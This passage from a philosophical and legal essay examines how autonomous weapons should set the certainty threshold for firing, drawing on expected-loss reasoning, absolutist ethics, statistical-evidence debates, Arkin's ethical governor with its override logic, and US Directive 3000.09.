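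States have written the same principle into their declarations on the Protocol. The UK's declaration refers to information "reasonably available" at the relevant time. Algeria's, as recorded in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, bases judgment of a decision on the circumstances, means and information available at the time.

Judging an attack by its result would be unfair. If 20 officers each attack a target with a well-founded probability of 0.95 of being lawful, about one of them will be wrong. Judging by results would condemn that officer for the same decision the other 19 made, and would excuse a reckless officer who happened to hit a soldier. A rule also has to guide people before they know the result.

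With a human crew, investigators use recordings and memories to reconstruct what people knew. A governor could log every image, score and assertion, and the software version that produced them. Investigators could then replay the decision and test whether a different threshold τ or another sensor would have changed it. This would remove much of the argument about what information the weapon had, but it would become harder to define which information was "available".

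Said's review found that video had shown a child near the car about two minutes before the missile launch. The team hadn't noticed the child, and he said it was easy to miss. That may excuse a tired analyst watching a screen, but it is a weaker excuse for a machine that has processed every frame. However, investigators who know where to look will nearly always find a frame that reveals the mistake. It would be fairer to ask whether a well-designed detector, tested before the mission, should have found the child without knowing where to look.

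Relevant information may also be stored elsewhere on a network, where the people planning a strike don't see it. In 2026 an American strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, killing an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* cites defence officials who said that the US government had intelligence that the building had been converted into a school, but that it never reached the planners. If "available" information means only what the planners had in front of them, they may have acted reasonably despite their mistake, but if it includes what they could have obtained with a feasible check, the intelligence they missed counts against them.

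Automation strengthens the case for the second reading. In *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (2011), Marchant, Allenby, Arkin and colleagues expect robots to combine more information from more sources, and far faster, than a soldier could before firing. If they are right, the weapon's users have more information reasonably available to them and fewer excuses for missing some of it. An armed force that claims this speed as an advantage of its robots can't easily also ask for the allowance the law makes for a soldier's limited view.

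The American Manual also requires an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective. Software has no honest beliefs, so this requirement has to apply to the people who rely on it, and their information includes the system's test results. Suppose an officer has a report showing that 20% of the trucks the system scores at 0.95 are civilian. She can't reasonably treat that score as 95% certainty, even if the log shows that the governor worked as designed.

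Unlike a soldier, who makes one decision at a time, a governor applies the same rule to every target. If a calibrated system attacks 1,000 targets that each score 0.95, its users can predict before the first launch that about 50 of the attacks will be mistakes. Each attack might pass the test of reasonable belief, and the treaty's rules on doubt, which were written for individual decisions, set no limit on the total number of mistakes.

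Logs help only if someone compares them with what is later learned about the people killed. According to an unreleased Pentagon report covered in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the department's civilian-protection centre got rid of most of its staff and a database of its records. At the same time, it was building an AI assistant to speed up its work.

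## Whether a fixed threshold is morally defensible

The law does not specify a number, so an officer who sets the threshold τ at 0.95 needs some other reason to prefer it to 0.80 or 0.99. She could start by comparing the harm of attacking an unlawful target with the harm of failing to attack a lawful one.

### The expected-loss threshold

Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, W the loss from a wrongful engagement and M the loss from a missed one. Attacking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × W. Holding fire is a mistake with probability p, so its expected loss is p × M. Attacking has the lower expected loss when

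(1 − p) × W < p × M

Adding p × W to both sides gives W < p × (W + M), and dividing by W + M gives

p > W / (W + M)

So the threshold depends only on the ratio of W to M:

| Ratio of W to M | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 19 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.99 |
| 999 to 1 | 0.999 |

The formula also shows how a given threshold weighs the two kinds of error. An officer who sets τ at 0.95 is implicitly treating one wrongful engagement as being as bad as 19 missed ones. Raising τ by only 0.04, to 0.99, makes a wrongful engagement count about five times as much.

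Holding fire can be right even when a target is probably lawful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson that helps explain why. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it but not cure it. Of the two alternatives, drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A, even though it is certainly not the best of the three, because a death is so much worse than an incomplete cure. Similarly, holding fire on a target that has a 0.90 probability of being lawful is probably a mistake, but one that does little harm.

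The loss from holding fire, M, depends on the target. Suppose W, the harm of a wrongful attack, is 100 units. If the target is a soldier asleep far from the front, the law allows an attack but little is lost by leaving him alone, so M might be 1 and the threshold 0.99. If he is driving ammunition to the front, M might be 5 and the threshold 0.952. If he is about to fire into a crowded market and nothing else can stop him, M might be 100 and the threshold 0.50.

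M also depends on what happens if the weapon waits. An 80% chance of catching the same man tomorrow, before he does any harm, reduces M to a fifth of its value. If M would otherwise be 25, it falls to 5, and the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.952. W can change too. If an army wants to destroy a truck only for its cargo, and nine people are riding in it instead of one, W rises from 100 to 900. With M still at 5, the threshold rises to 0.994.

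The formula sets no lower limit on the threshold. If the man at the market would kill so many people that M is 300, the threshold is 0.25, and by the formula the weapon should shoot someone who is three times as likely to be innocent as guilty. Some people accept this. Others think it shows that the formula leaves something out, and much of the philosophical argument is about what is missing.

### Can a robot afford more caution than a soldier?

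We can use the formula to check Arkin's claim that a robot can be more cautious than a soldier because it does not need to protect itself.

A soldier who holds fire on an enemy may be killed, so his M includes the risk to himself. Suppose W is 100, the ordinary military loss from a missed engagement is 5, and the risk to the soldier adds 20. His threshold is then 100/125, or 0.80. For a robot whose destruction costs only money, the extra 20 nearly disappears, and the threshold rises to about 100/105, or 0.95. The robot should therefore hold fire when its certainty about a target is between 0.80 and 0.95, a range in which the soldier may shoot. Arkin is right that the robot's threshold should be higher, and with these numbers the difference is large.

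The difference between the robot's threshold and the soldier's shrinks when the robot is protecting other people. If a missed engagement also endangers a patrol, adding 60 units of harm in both cases, the robot's threshold falls to 0.61 and the soldier's to 0.54. The difference also shrinks if soldiers should accept some danger for the sake of civilians. Counting only half the risk to the soldier raises his threshold from 0.80 to 0.87.

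Arkin also compares the robot with a soldier on the ground. Yet operators in Nevada, he notes in the same article, already control aircraft that drop bombs in Afghanistan and Iraq. These operators are in no more danger than the robot, so they have the same M and the same threshold. The extra caution is justified because nobody on the attacking side is at risk, and remote control achieves that without giving the weapon any autonomy.

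An army may also attack more often when its own soldiers are not at risk, so a higher threshold can still lead to more wrongful attacks. The philosopher Robert Sparrow warns in *Robots and Respect* that weapons which keep a state's own troops safe make war more likely. If soldiers would have made 100 attacks, each with a 0.80 probability of being justified, about 20 would have been wrongful. If robots make 1,000 attacks at a probability of 0.95, about 50 are wrongful.

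Under the formula, if one such attack is acceptable, so are all 1,000. With W at 19 and M at 1, the 50 wrongful engagements count for 950 units, the same as holding fire every time and missing 950 lawful targets. But while the commander can honestly hope that a single attack won't be a mistake, she can expect between about 36 and 64 mistakes in 1,000 independent ones, and the chance of none is effectively zero.

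Simple addition may also understate the harm. The fiftieth wrongful attack in a district may do more damage than the first if, for instance, survivors have by then stopped going to market or joined the enemy. If W doubles from 19 to 38 during a campaign, τ should rise from 0.95 to 0.974.

### One value or several

If the right threshold depends on the stakes, a fixed one will often be wrong, but it has practical advantages. Operators and lawyers know before the mission what the weapon will do with a given score. Testers can concentrate on targets that pass one threshold, whereas each additional value of τ needs its own trials. A sliding threshold also needs an estimate of M for each target, which relies on a commander's guess about what the enemy will do next. No trial can show whether such guesses are calibrated, and commanders make them under pressure, as they did before the Kabul strike.

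The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If W is the harm of wrongly firing and M is the harm of wrongly holding fire, a fixed threshold τ of 0.952 is right when W is 100 and M is 5.

- Suppose M is really 50 and the target scores 0.90. The governor holds fire, with an expected loss of 45. Attacking would have had an expected loss of 10, so the rigid threshold costs 35 units.
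- Suppose instead that τ slides, and that frightened people estimate M at 50 when it is really 5. The threshold falls to 0.67, and the weapon attacks a target that scores 0.70. The expected loss is 30 instead of 3.5, so the flexible threshold costs 26.5 units.

The two harms are similar, so the choice depends mostly on how often real emergencies occur compared with false ones. An armed force could estimate this from its own records by comparing the threats its commanders reported with what then happened. Without such a comparison, the fixed threshold seems safer to me only in the sense that when it errs, the robot holds its fire, and the people in the market might reasonably disagree that this is safer.

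The abrupt change at a fixed threshold matters less than it seems if the threshold is in the right place, because attacking and holding fire have about the same expected loss there. With W at 95 and M at 5, the threshold is 0.95. At a score of 0.94, attacking has an expected loss of 5.7 and holding fire has one of 4.7, so the wrong choice adds only one unit. If M is really 50, however, holding fire at 0.94 has an expected loss of 47, compared with 5.7 for attacking, so a threshold of 0.95 is much too high.

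An enemy can exploit a fixed threshold. Fighters who learn what keeps a truck at 0.94 can hide their rifles under a tarpaulin, put a few hoes on top and drive past the drone every day. Secrecy would make this harder, but it would also keep farm workers from learning what to avoid. A sliding threshold is open to worse abuse, because if talk of an imminent bombing lowers τ, the enemy can fake that talk and cause the weapon to kill civilians.

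An armed force could compromise by fixing a few thresholds in advance, such as 0.99 for ordinary targets and 0.95 for those about to kill someone. This keeps most of the predictability of a single threshold, and testers have only two thresholds to check. Some philosophers who reject the expected-loss formula also favour more than one threshold. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) finds thresholds that vary with the seriousness of a duty much more plausible than a single threshold for every duty.

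### Two targets at 0.96

Many people think that killing an innocent person is forbidden, not just very bad. Absolutists hold that no benefit, however large, can justify it. For them, no value of M could outweigh W, so they can't get a usable threshold from the formula.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) sets out three options for people who hold that killing an innocent person is always wrong. They can forbid any action that has some chance of killing an innocent person, which would rule out fighting altogether. They can forbid only actions that are certain to do so, but almost nothing is certain, so the rule would almost never apply. Or they can forbid an action when the chance exceeds some limit, as a governor with a fixed threshold τ does.

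Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that a fixed limit on the acceptable chance of killing an innocent person leads to contradictory verdicts. Tarsney retells their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers on different routes down a mountain are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. He may shoot a skier who intends to kill, but not one who has no idea what he is doing. For each skier, the chance of innocence is just below the limit, so the marksman may shoot him. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is above the limit, so he may not shoot both.

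If τ is 0.95 and two gunmen on separate roofs are each a lawful target with probability 0.96, the governor approves an attack on either man. If the probabilities are independent, the probability that both are lawful targets is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92, so a governor that treats the pair as one target would block the attack. This resembles the problem of combining several facts within one attack, where a single false statement makes the whole attack wrong, but here a mistake about the second man doesn't make killing the first wrongful.

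Huemer calls this principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes special cases, such as a bomb with two wires, where cutting either one alone would defuse it but cutting both would set it off. The gunmen are on separate roofs and have no such connection.

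Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply that the threshold view avoids the contradiction if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. The first gunman can object to a 4% chance that the weapon is killing him wrongly. He gains no further complaint when someone on another roof faces the same chance. The 0.92 therefore doesn't measure the risk to any one person, and the governor may approve both attacks. This suits Arkin's design, which compares each target's score with τ separately.

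Huemer objects that a view of this kind ranks some options absurdly. Suppose the limit is a 10% risk of wrongly killing any one person, and a soldier has three ways to end a just war. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a noncombatant. He can bomb a building containing 500 people, with a 10% chance that they are all noncombatants and a 90% chance that they are all combatants. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million noncombatants. Only the first option breaks the limit, because the other two expose no individual to a risk above 10%. Yet the expected numbers of innocent dead are about 0.1, 50 and 1,000,000, respectively.

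This is a good objection to using the individual limit alone. A governor could also cap the expected number of wrongful deaths in each attack, which would rule out the second and third options without forbidding separate shots at the two gunmen. But the cap adds up risks to different people, which the appeal to individual objections was supposed to make unnecessary.

Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008), a reply to Jackson and Smith, also defends a version of the threshold view. Huemer examines another possible defence, which applies the limit to the combined risk of a whole series of actions. After shooting one gunman, the marksman may not shoot the other, because the combined risk would exceed the limit. That sounds reasonable for two shots but not for a thousand. Keeping the chance of even one wrongful engagement below 5% over 1,000 independent attacks would require a probability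 of about 0.99995 that each target is legitimate.

It is also unclear who the budget belongs to. If every weapon in the army shares one, a drone may have to spare a target today because of what another drone did yesterday. If each drone has its own, the army can get a fresh budget by launching a new drone. Huemer makes the same point about juries, which would need different standards of proof depending on the cases their members had decided before.

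Tarsney suggests that absolutists should judge each choice separately and never the series. He considers a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney counts this as two choices if the marksman could also have shot either skier alone. If the marksman can only shoot both or neither, it is one choice and the risk is too high. By this rule, the drone would be allowed to drop one bomb on both gunmen only if it could also have attacked them separately. Tarsney admits that this result is extremely counterintuitive, but he thinks the alternatives are worse for an absolutist.

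He shows why with a series of small steps. Suppose someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do so independently, although at least one innocent person is practically certain (0.99996) to die. If a thousand people may do it, one person may do it a thousand times, then all at once, and then by pressing a single button. It should make no difference if exactly ten of the thousand targets are innocent, or if she knows the names of those ten. She may then kill ten people she knows to be innocent to save 10,000, so absolutism is false. An army that makes 1,000 attacks, each at 0.99 certainty, has already taken some of these steps.

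Anyone who defends a fixed threshold must also explain why it should be one number rather than another. Tarsney asks what could make an action acceptable at a 27% risk of wrongdoing and forbidden at 28%, and notes that Jackson and Smith (2016) press a similar objection in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*. His own answer assumes that respecting an absolute duty is better than any ordinary gain, and that breaking it is worse than any ordinary loss. For every possible level of value, he then compares two options' chances of turning out at least that well. In the simplest cases, once the chance of breaking the duty reaches one half, the safe option's chances are at least as good at every level and better at some, so choosing the risky option is irrational.

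This gives a threshold of 0.50 without assigning a number to W. But 0.50 is far too low for killing, and Tarsney himself says a judge shouldn't stop worrying about punishing the innocent just because the risk is 0.49. He presents 0.50 as a minimum, to which an absolutist can add stricter requirements.

Huemer concludes that it is simpler to give up the absolute prohibition. If certainly killing an innocent person counts against an action with weight W, then a probability q of doing so counts against it with weight q × W. This is the expected-loss formula, and it passes the two-gunmen test. Attacking both gunmen doubles both the expected loss from wrongful engagements and the expected loss avoided, so if each attack is justified, the pair is too. W can still be enormous, but Huemer rejects the idea that nothing could outweigh it.

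Tenenbaum thinks this takes too much from consequentialism, the view that only results matter. Multiplying by probabilities makes sense for someone trying to maximise some value, like an investor comparing returns. A duty not to kill isn't an instruction to minimise the number of killings, so there is no obvious reason to apply the same method to it. He agrees that risk matters. In his example, a driver may take famine relief across a field if children are very unlikely to be playing there, but not if children often play there. This shows that a higher risk makes an action harder to justify, but it doesn't show that anyone has to multiply by probabilities.

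### What Haque, Lazar and Guerrero require

In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), Adil Haque, a legal scholar at Rutgers University, combines a fixed minimum with a sliding scale for how certain a soldier must be before killing. A soldier may not intentionally kill someone unless he reasonably believes that the person is a lawful target, however much the attack would achieve. Above that minimum, the certainty he needs depends on the stakes. He must also take precautions against a mistake, even at some risk to himself.

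A programmer could implement this by using the formula but never letting the threshold fall below the minimum. With a minimum of, say, 0.80, the weapon would not shoot the man at the market on a probability of 0.25, or even 0.75. Haque's minimum is a standard of reasonable belief, not a percentage, so somebody would still have to choose the 0.80. His demand that soldiers accept some risk also reduces the advantage Arkin claims for robots.

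The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *In Dubious Battle* (2018), rejects as unworkable a fixed standard modelled on the criminal courts' proof beyond reasonable doubt. He prefers to express duties as weights in an expected-value calculation. Intentionally killing an innocent person can then weigh far more than failing to save one, which makes W large compared with M, but the threshold still varies from case to case. Tarsney objects that this kind of approach gives up most of what made duty-based ethics distinctive.

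Lazar's later paper *Duty And Doubt* criticises several earlier attempts to combine duties with expected value because they never permit anyone to do less than the best. With a weapon, a target's score may be high enough to justify an attack without obliging anyone to carry it out, so a commander who lets the sleeping soldier live does not have to explain that decision.

Alexander Guerrero's *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007) is mainly about killing animals. He argues that if someone knows that she doesn't know whether a living thing has significant moral status, she is blameworthy for killing it unless she believes that something of substantial moral importance compels her to. A farm worker and a soldier have the same moral status, so to apply this principle to war, one has to extend it to uncertainty about whether the weapon may attack a person. On the extended version, a commander who knows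 that she doesn't know who is in a truck needs a compelling reason to fire at it. Saving a crowd would be one, but destroying a routine convoy probably wouldn't.

Guerrero's principle is about blame and gives no number, but it changes the default, because a score of 0.95 isn't in itself a reason to kill anyone. A governor with τ fixed at 0.95 would treat a man asleep in a hut as a combatant if his score were 0.96. Under Lazar's approach, the governor would spare him if leaving him alone would do little harm. It would also spare him under the extended version of Guerrero's principle, and probably under Haque's sliding scale. On all three views, a fixed τ of 0.95 is too low when the attack isn't urgent.

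### Killing on group statistics

A very high probability may still fall short of knowledge, as with a lottery ticket that is almost certain to lose. The same doubt arises when a robot rates a man as very likely to be a legitimate target mainly because of where he lives.

Judith Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) discusses a case similar to that of the blue bus. A taxi causes a crash, six of the ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab and four to Green Cab, and there is no other evidence. The probability that Red Cab is responsible is 0.6, which meets the civil standard of "more likely than not", but it seems wrong to make the company pay. Thomson argues that the court needs individualized evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in question. If a witness reports a red taxi, the taxi's colour helped to cause the report. But the number of red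 taxis in town would have been the same whichever taxi had caused the crash, so a verdict based on that number would be right only by luck.

A camera image of a rifle is individualized in this sense, because the rifle helps to produce the image. The share of fighters in the man's district is not individualized, because it would be the same whether or not he fought.

Critics reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). Courts trust a witness because witnesses like her are usually right, just as engineers trust a detector because it was right about other people. DNA evidence is persuasive because so few people share a profile. If a detector and a district statistic each give a calibrated probability of 0.95 that a target is legitimate, a thousand attacks will produce about 50 wrongful ones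 either way, and it is hard to see how using the detector would be better for the people killed in them.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argue in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012) that if courts punish people for belonging to a group, an individual gains nothing by obeying the law, because the evidence against him will be the same whatever he does. The same reasoning applies to war. If a drone attacks every man on a certain road, a man who lives there has no reason to stay out of the fighting. He can protect himself by not carrying a weapon if the drone attacks only those it has seen carrying one.

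In a variation on a well-known legal example, a camera sees 20 men in a compound. Nineteen of them fire on a patrol while the other hides behind a wall, but the picture is too poor to show which one hid. Each man is a lawful target with probability 0.95. The governor approves an attack on each man, but attacking all 20 is certain to kill the one who hid. Many people who would accept 20 unrelated attacks at 0.95 will object to these, yet the expected number of wrongful deaths is one in both cases. Tarsney's series of steps includes the same kind of change, from independent risks to a guaranteed number of deaths. Either the certainty makes a moral difference, or the 20 unrelated attacks are as objectionable as the attack on the compound.

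A governor can meet Thomson's concern without ignoring group statistics. It needs base rates to interpret an alert, and in most towns they protect people by lowering the score. But they can also supply nearly all the evidence against someone. In a district where 95% of the men are fighters, the odds that a given man is a fighter start at 19 to 1. Reaching a probability of 0.99 then takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 5, which his being out after dark might provide.

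The designer could add a second test, requiring the evidence about the man himself to have a likelihood ratio of at least 99, whatever his district. This would protect him in the fighters' district, where the ordinary test is less strict. In a town with 2% combatants, the ordinary test is already much stricter than the second, since reaching 0.99 there takes a ratio of about 4,850. The second test would cause missed engagements in places where most men are fighters, but it would prevent the weapon from killing a man mainly because of who his neighbours are.

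### Whether accuracy settles the matter

Suppose a governor is right about 99% of its targets, and soldiers in the same town are right about 90% of theirs. Arkin would count this as a clear success, because his aim is a robot that behaves better than soldiers do. Sparrow thinks robots may turn out to be more reliable than people in places with few civilians, such as in submarine warfare or air combat, but he doubts that beating soldiers is the right test.

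Sparrow suggests that the standard is perfection when an innocent life is at stake. Nobody could justify deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that others kill three. An army can reasonably demand perfection of soldiers, even if they seldom achieve it, because they can choose to obey. On this view, sending out robots that are certain to attack some civilians is defensible only if the final death toll is all that matters. If the attacker owes something to each noncombatant, "the merely statistical form of discrimination achievable by robots may be insufficient".

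Sparrow's standard covers deliberate and negligent attacks, but soldiers also make honest mistakes, and an army that allowed none would have to stop fighting. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether using a weapon with a known error rate of 1% is negligent. A commander who sends soldiers into the town knows that they will make more mistakes than the weapon would. The soldiers' freedom to obey matters in deciding whom to blame, but it does little for the farm worker in the truck, who would presumably rather face the weapon that makes fewer mistakes.

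Brian Williams, who has written about the American drone campaign in Pakistan, argued that people in the tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the far more destructive operations of the Pakistani army. Sparrow answers that such a choice is coerced. It may be rational for them to prefer the lesser danger, but their preference doesn't justify either kind of attack. He is right that their preference doesn't show the war to be just, but it still gives a commander who is going to attack anyway a reason to choose the more accurate weapon.

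Sparrow's other argument, which doesn't depend on accuracy, starts from Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, an attacker must treat the enemy as a person, in a way the enemy could recognise as directed at him. If the robot decides whom to kill, there may be no one who stands in this relationship to the victim. Sparrow admits that one can also see the robot as a tool of the officer who launches it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates doesn't know whom she will kill either, and most people don't conclude from this that cruise missiles are forbidden.

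Sparrow relies on what the choice of weapon expresses. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on shared conventions, and Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill. If he is right, raising the certainty threshold τ from 0.95 to 0.9999 would not answer the objection, because using robots to kill would be wrong even if they made fewer mistakes. He concedes that relying on convention makes the case weaker than opponents of these weapons might like. Conventions change, and people who had grown used to armed robots might no longer see their use as an insult.

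## Who sets the threshold and who may change it

Somebody has to enter the threshold into the software, whether a commander wants a fixed threshold, a sliding one or a fixed minimum. Arkin's design divides control over the threshold among several people and one component of the machine, with much stronger safeguards on some of their decisions than on others.

### The powers in Arkin's design

The design doesn't specify who chooses the certainty threshold τ for each class of target. Arkin and colleagues describe a library of earlier missions, with expert ethicists' opinions on them, that the operator must read before deploying the robot. A planner choosing τ could use such a library to find out which thresholds had led to mistakes, if it recorded the certainty scores as well as the outcomes.

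Two authorised people must separately approve any change to the coded law of war ("two-key" permission). The published design does not require this for changes to the certainty threshold, τ. An officer would therefore need a colleague's approval to delete the rule against bombing hospitals, but she might be able to lower τ for combatants from 0.99 to 0.60 on her own. Lowering τ this far could easily lead to more deaths than deleting the rule, and a lawyer who later inspected only the rules would not notice the change.

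In the 2007 design, the ethical adaptor may raise the threshold τ after an error but never lower it. The version that the group later built takes away weapons instead of changing τ. Letting a machine adjust itself only towards caution is sensible, but a single error is a poor reason to raise τ. If a calibrated system makes 100 independent attacks with an average score of 0.98, about two will be mistakes. An adaptor that raised τ after every mistake would gradually stop the weapon from firing at all, although its scores were accurate. If there were eight mistakes, the scores would probably be wrong, because accurate scores would lead to that many only about one time in a thousand. It would then be safer to ground the weapon than to raise τ.

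Before the mission, a program called the responsibility advisor shows the operator each obligation to attack. She has to accept them one by one, then type her name to take responsibility for the mission. The advisor's explanations are supposed to cover how the robot determines who is a combatant, so they could naturally include τ and the error rate that testers measured at that value. But the paper on the advisor never mentions τ, so an operator could accept responsibility for the mission without having seen the threshold.

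Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor by having an experimenter pose as a naive user and prepare two missions. One was the attack on the funeral, and the other was based on a video in which an American helicopter pilot is ordered to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions in both cases. The test covered only what the screens displayed, and the group left for later experiments whether people who read them obey the law of war more often.

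### Overriding a refusal

The design also considers letting people override the governor. The software stores the governor's verdict in a variable called Permission-to-Fire, and an override reverses it:

final permission = governor's permission XOR override

XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

| Governor's verdict | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Off | The weapon can't fire |
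| Hold fire | On | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | Off | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | On | The weapon can't fire |

Two people, ideally the operator and her immediate superior, must give coded authorisation to force the weapon to fire. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. One person can stop the weapon without giving a reason. This difference makes sense because a mistaken stop causes only a missed engagement.

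The formula doesn't preserve the difference, however. Suppose an operator sees children near a truck that the governor has cleared, and presses the override to stop the attack. In the next cycle the truck's score drops below τ, so the governor withdraws its permission. If her override is still on, exactly one input is true again, and the weapon can fire. One person has then enabled an attack by trying to prevent it. A real system might catch this, since Arkin and colleagues want separate procedures for forcing and stopping an attack, but an engineer who coded the formula literally would build in the fault. It would be safer to use separate inputs:

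final permission = (governor permits OR two people force it) AND nobody has pressed stop

Under the XOR formula, an override can permit an attack on a target below the threshold τ, because the formula reverses a refusal whatever the reason for it. The paper makes no exception for targets that failed the discrimination test.

The paper's description of the operator's screen suggests the opposite. The screen shows each prohibition that the attack would violate, with an explanation, and the operator ticks it off before the system removes it. The discrimination test isn't one of these prohibitions, so if the override only removes prohibitions, a target below τ still fails the test and the weapon doesn't fire.

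If the override does reverse the verdict, the operator may get the least warning when she has the least information about the targets. For identified soldiers in a cemetery, she would see an explanation of the rule on cultural property. For an unidentified group in the same cemetery, she might see no violation, because that rule applies only to identified targets. She might see a notice that no obligation to fire exists, which understates the problem when nobody knows who the people are.

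Arkin and colleagues justify the override with the political philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that leaders may break the laws of war only in the face of an imminent catastrophe. A catastrophe may justify setting aside a rule, or even acting on weaker evidence, but it provides no evidence about who is in a truck. When the problem is a low score, the operator should have to supply evidence. Suppose the truck scores 0.85 and the threshold τ is 0.95. If the operator has independently identified the people as soldiers, and is right 90% of the time about soldiers and civilians alike, her report has a likelihood ratio of 9. It raises the odds that they are soldiers from 5.7:1 to 51:1, a probability of 0.98, so the truck passes without an override. If she has no information of her own, overriding the governor lowers τ to 0.85 for this truck.

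The group generally advises against forcing the weapon to fire and says it may be wise to leave that option out of the design, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

### The people behind the number

An armed force would involve many more people than the operator and her superior, and most of them could change who gets attacked without altering the threshold τ.

| People | What they decide | How they can cause more wrongful engagements while τ stays at 0.95 |
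|---|---|---|
| Engineers | What "combatant" means in the training data; the default τ | They label too many kinds of people as combatants |
| Testers | Which targets to test, and how many | They test on easy targets, so the scores look more reliable than they are |
| Legal reviewers | Which uses of the weapon are lawful | They approve it for towns after tests in open country |
| Authors of rules of engagement, and those who code them | Which classes of target to attack | They define "convoy" so broadly that a wedding party qualifies |
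| Commanders | Where and when to use the weapon | They send it to a place with few combatants |
| Operators | Whether to approve doubtful targets | They accept the machine's label without checking |

The engineers' definition of a combatant may matter most because it is the hardest for outsiders to see. Suppose they count ordinary police officers as combatants, although the law usually treats police as civilians. Tests confirm that 950 of 1,000 people who pass the threshold match the engineers' definition. If 150 of those 950 are police officers, only 800 people are lawful targets, so the real error rate is 20%, although the tests measure it as 5%.

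Legal reviewers are best placed to notice this before the weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by Article 36 but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The article doesn't require states to publish their reviews or let outsiders check them.

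Such a review is difficult if the threshold changes from mission to mission. If lawyers approve a weapon with τ at 0.99 and a commander later lowers τ to 0.60, she is using a weapon they never examined. The lawyers could approve a minimum τ for each kind of place, and engineers could make the software reject anything lower. The lawyers would also have to approve the definition of each class and the range of base rates, for the reasons in the table.

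So many people are involved that it may be unclear whom to blame for a wrongful engagement. Sparrow argued in earlier work that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime by an autonomous weapon. Holding the commanding officer responsible, he argued, would be unjust to both the officer and the victims. Arkin and colleagues reply that the problem can be solved if people explicitly accept responsibility at each step, including those who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code.

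Their reply is right that investigators would know who had approved what. But a signature doesn't make it fair to blame someone who had no way of knowing the error rate. An operator who accepts a τ of 0.95 given honest test results has taken a risk she understood. If the engineers had counted police officers as combatants without telling her, her typed name would make their decision look like hers.

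### Deciding about people nobody has seen yet

In "Out of the Loop" (2013), the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher defend autonomous weapons against the charge that machines would make legal judgements. They argue that humans would decide in advance how much doubt is acceptable, and the weapon would only apply that threshold. A commander could set a stricter threshold for a town than for a tank battle in the desert.

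An obvious objection to having a commander set the threshold in advance is that the decision comes too early. The commander might decide on Monday how much doubt is acceptable about a man the drone won't find until Thursday. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the user of such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the law of war implicitly requires human judgement in each decision to kill, so on his view a number chosen beforehand can't replace looking at the individual case.

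Schmitt and Thurnher could answer that every rule applies to people its author hasn't met, and that rules of engagement already determine which strangers soldiers shoot. But a soldier can notice what the author of those rules didn't foresee, such as a festival at which everyone carries a ceremonial gun. A governor responds to the festival only if it changes a score or triggers a rule. Deciding in advance therefore gives up more for a governor than for a soldier, and how much more depends on how far conditions can change before the weapon fires.

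That suggests a partial remedy, which is to make the commander's approval lapse after a day, or as soon as the drone counts many more people than she assumed. Suppose she sets τ at 0.95 for a district where half the people are combatants, and an alert from the detector correctly scores 0.95. By Thursday, refugees have arrived and only a fifth of the people are combatants. The same alert should now score 0.83, so about one in six attacks on such alerts would be wrongful instead of one in twenty. If her approval had lapsed, someone would have had to look at the district again. This wouldn't satisfy Asaro, because the commander would still be judging a population rather than an individual, but it would limit how old and how general her judgement could be.

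### What the Pentagon and the UN talks ask for

The January 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 sets no certainty threshold or maximum error rate. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If they cannot, they must stop or request operator input. Developers must also minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

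The last requirement comes closest to limiting mistakes, but it fits a threshold poorly. A governor that is wrong about one truck in twenty because an officer set τ at 0.95 hasn't failed in the ordinary sense, because it is operating as its users chose. "Minimise" isn't a usable instruction either, because the officer could always reduce wrongful engagements by raising τ, up to the point where the weapon never fired.

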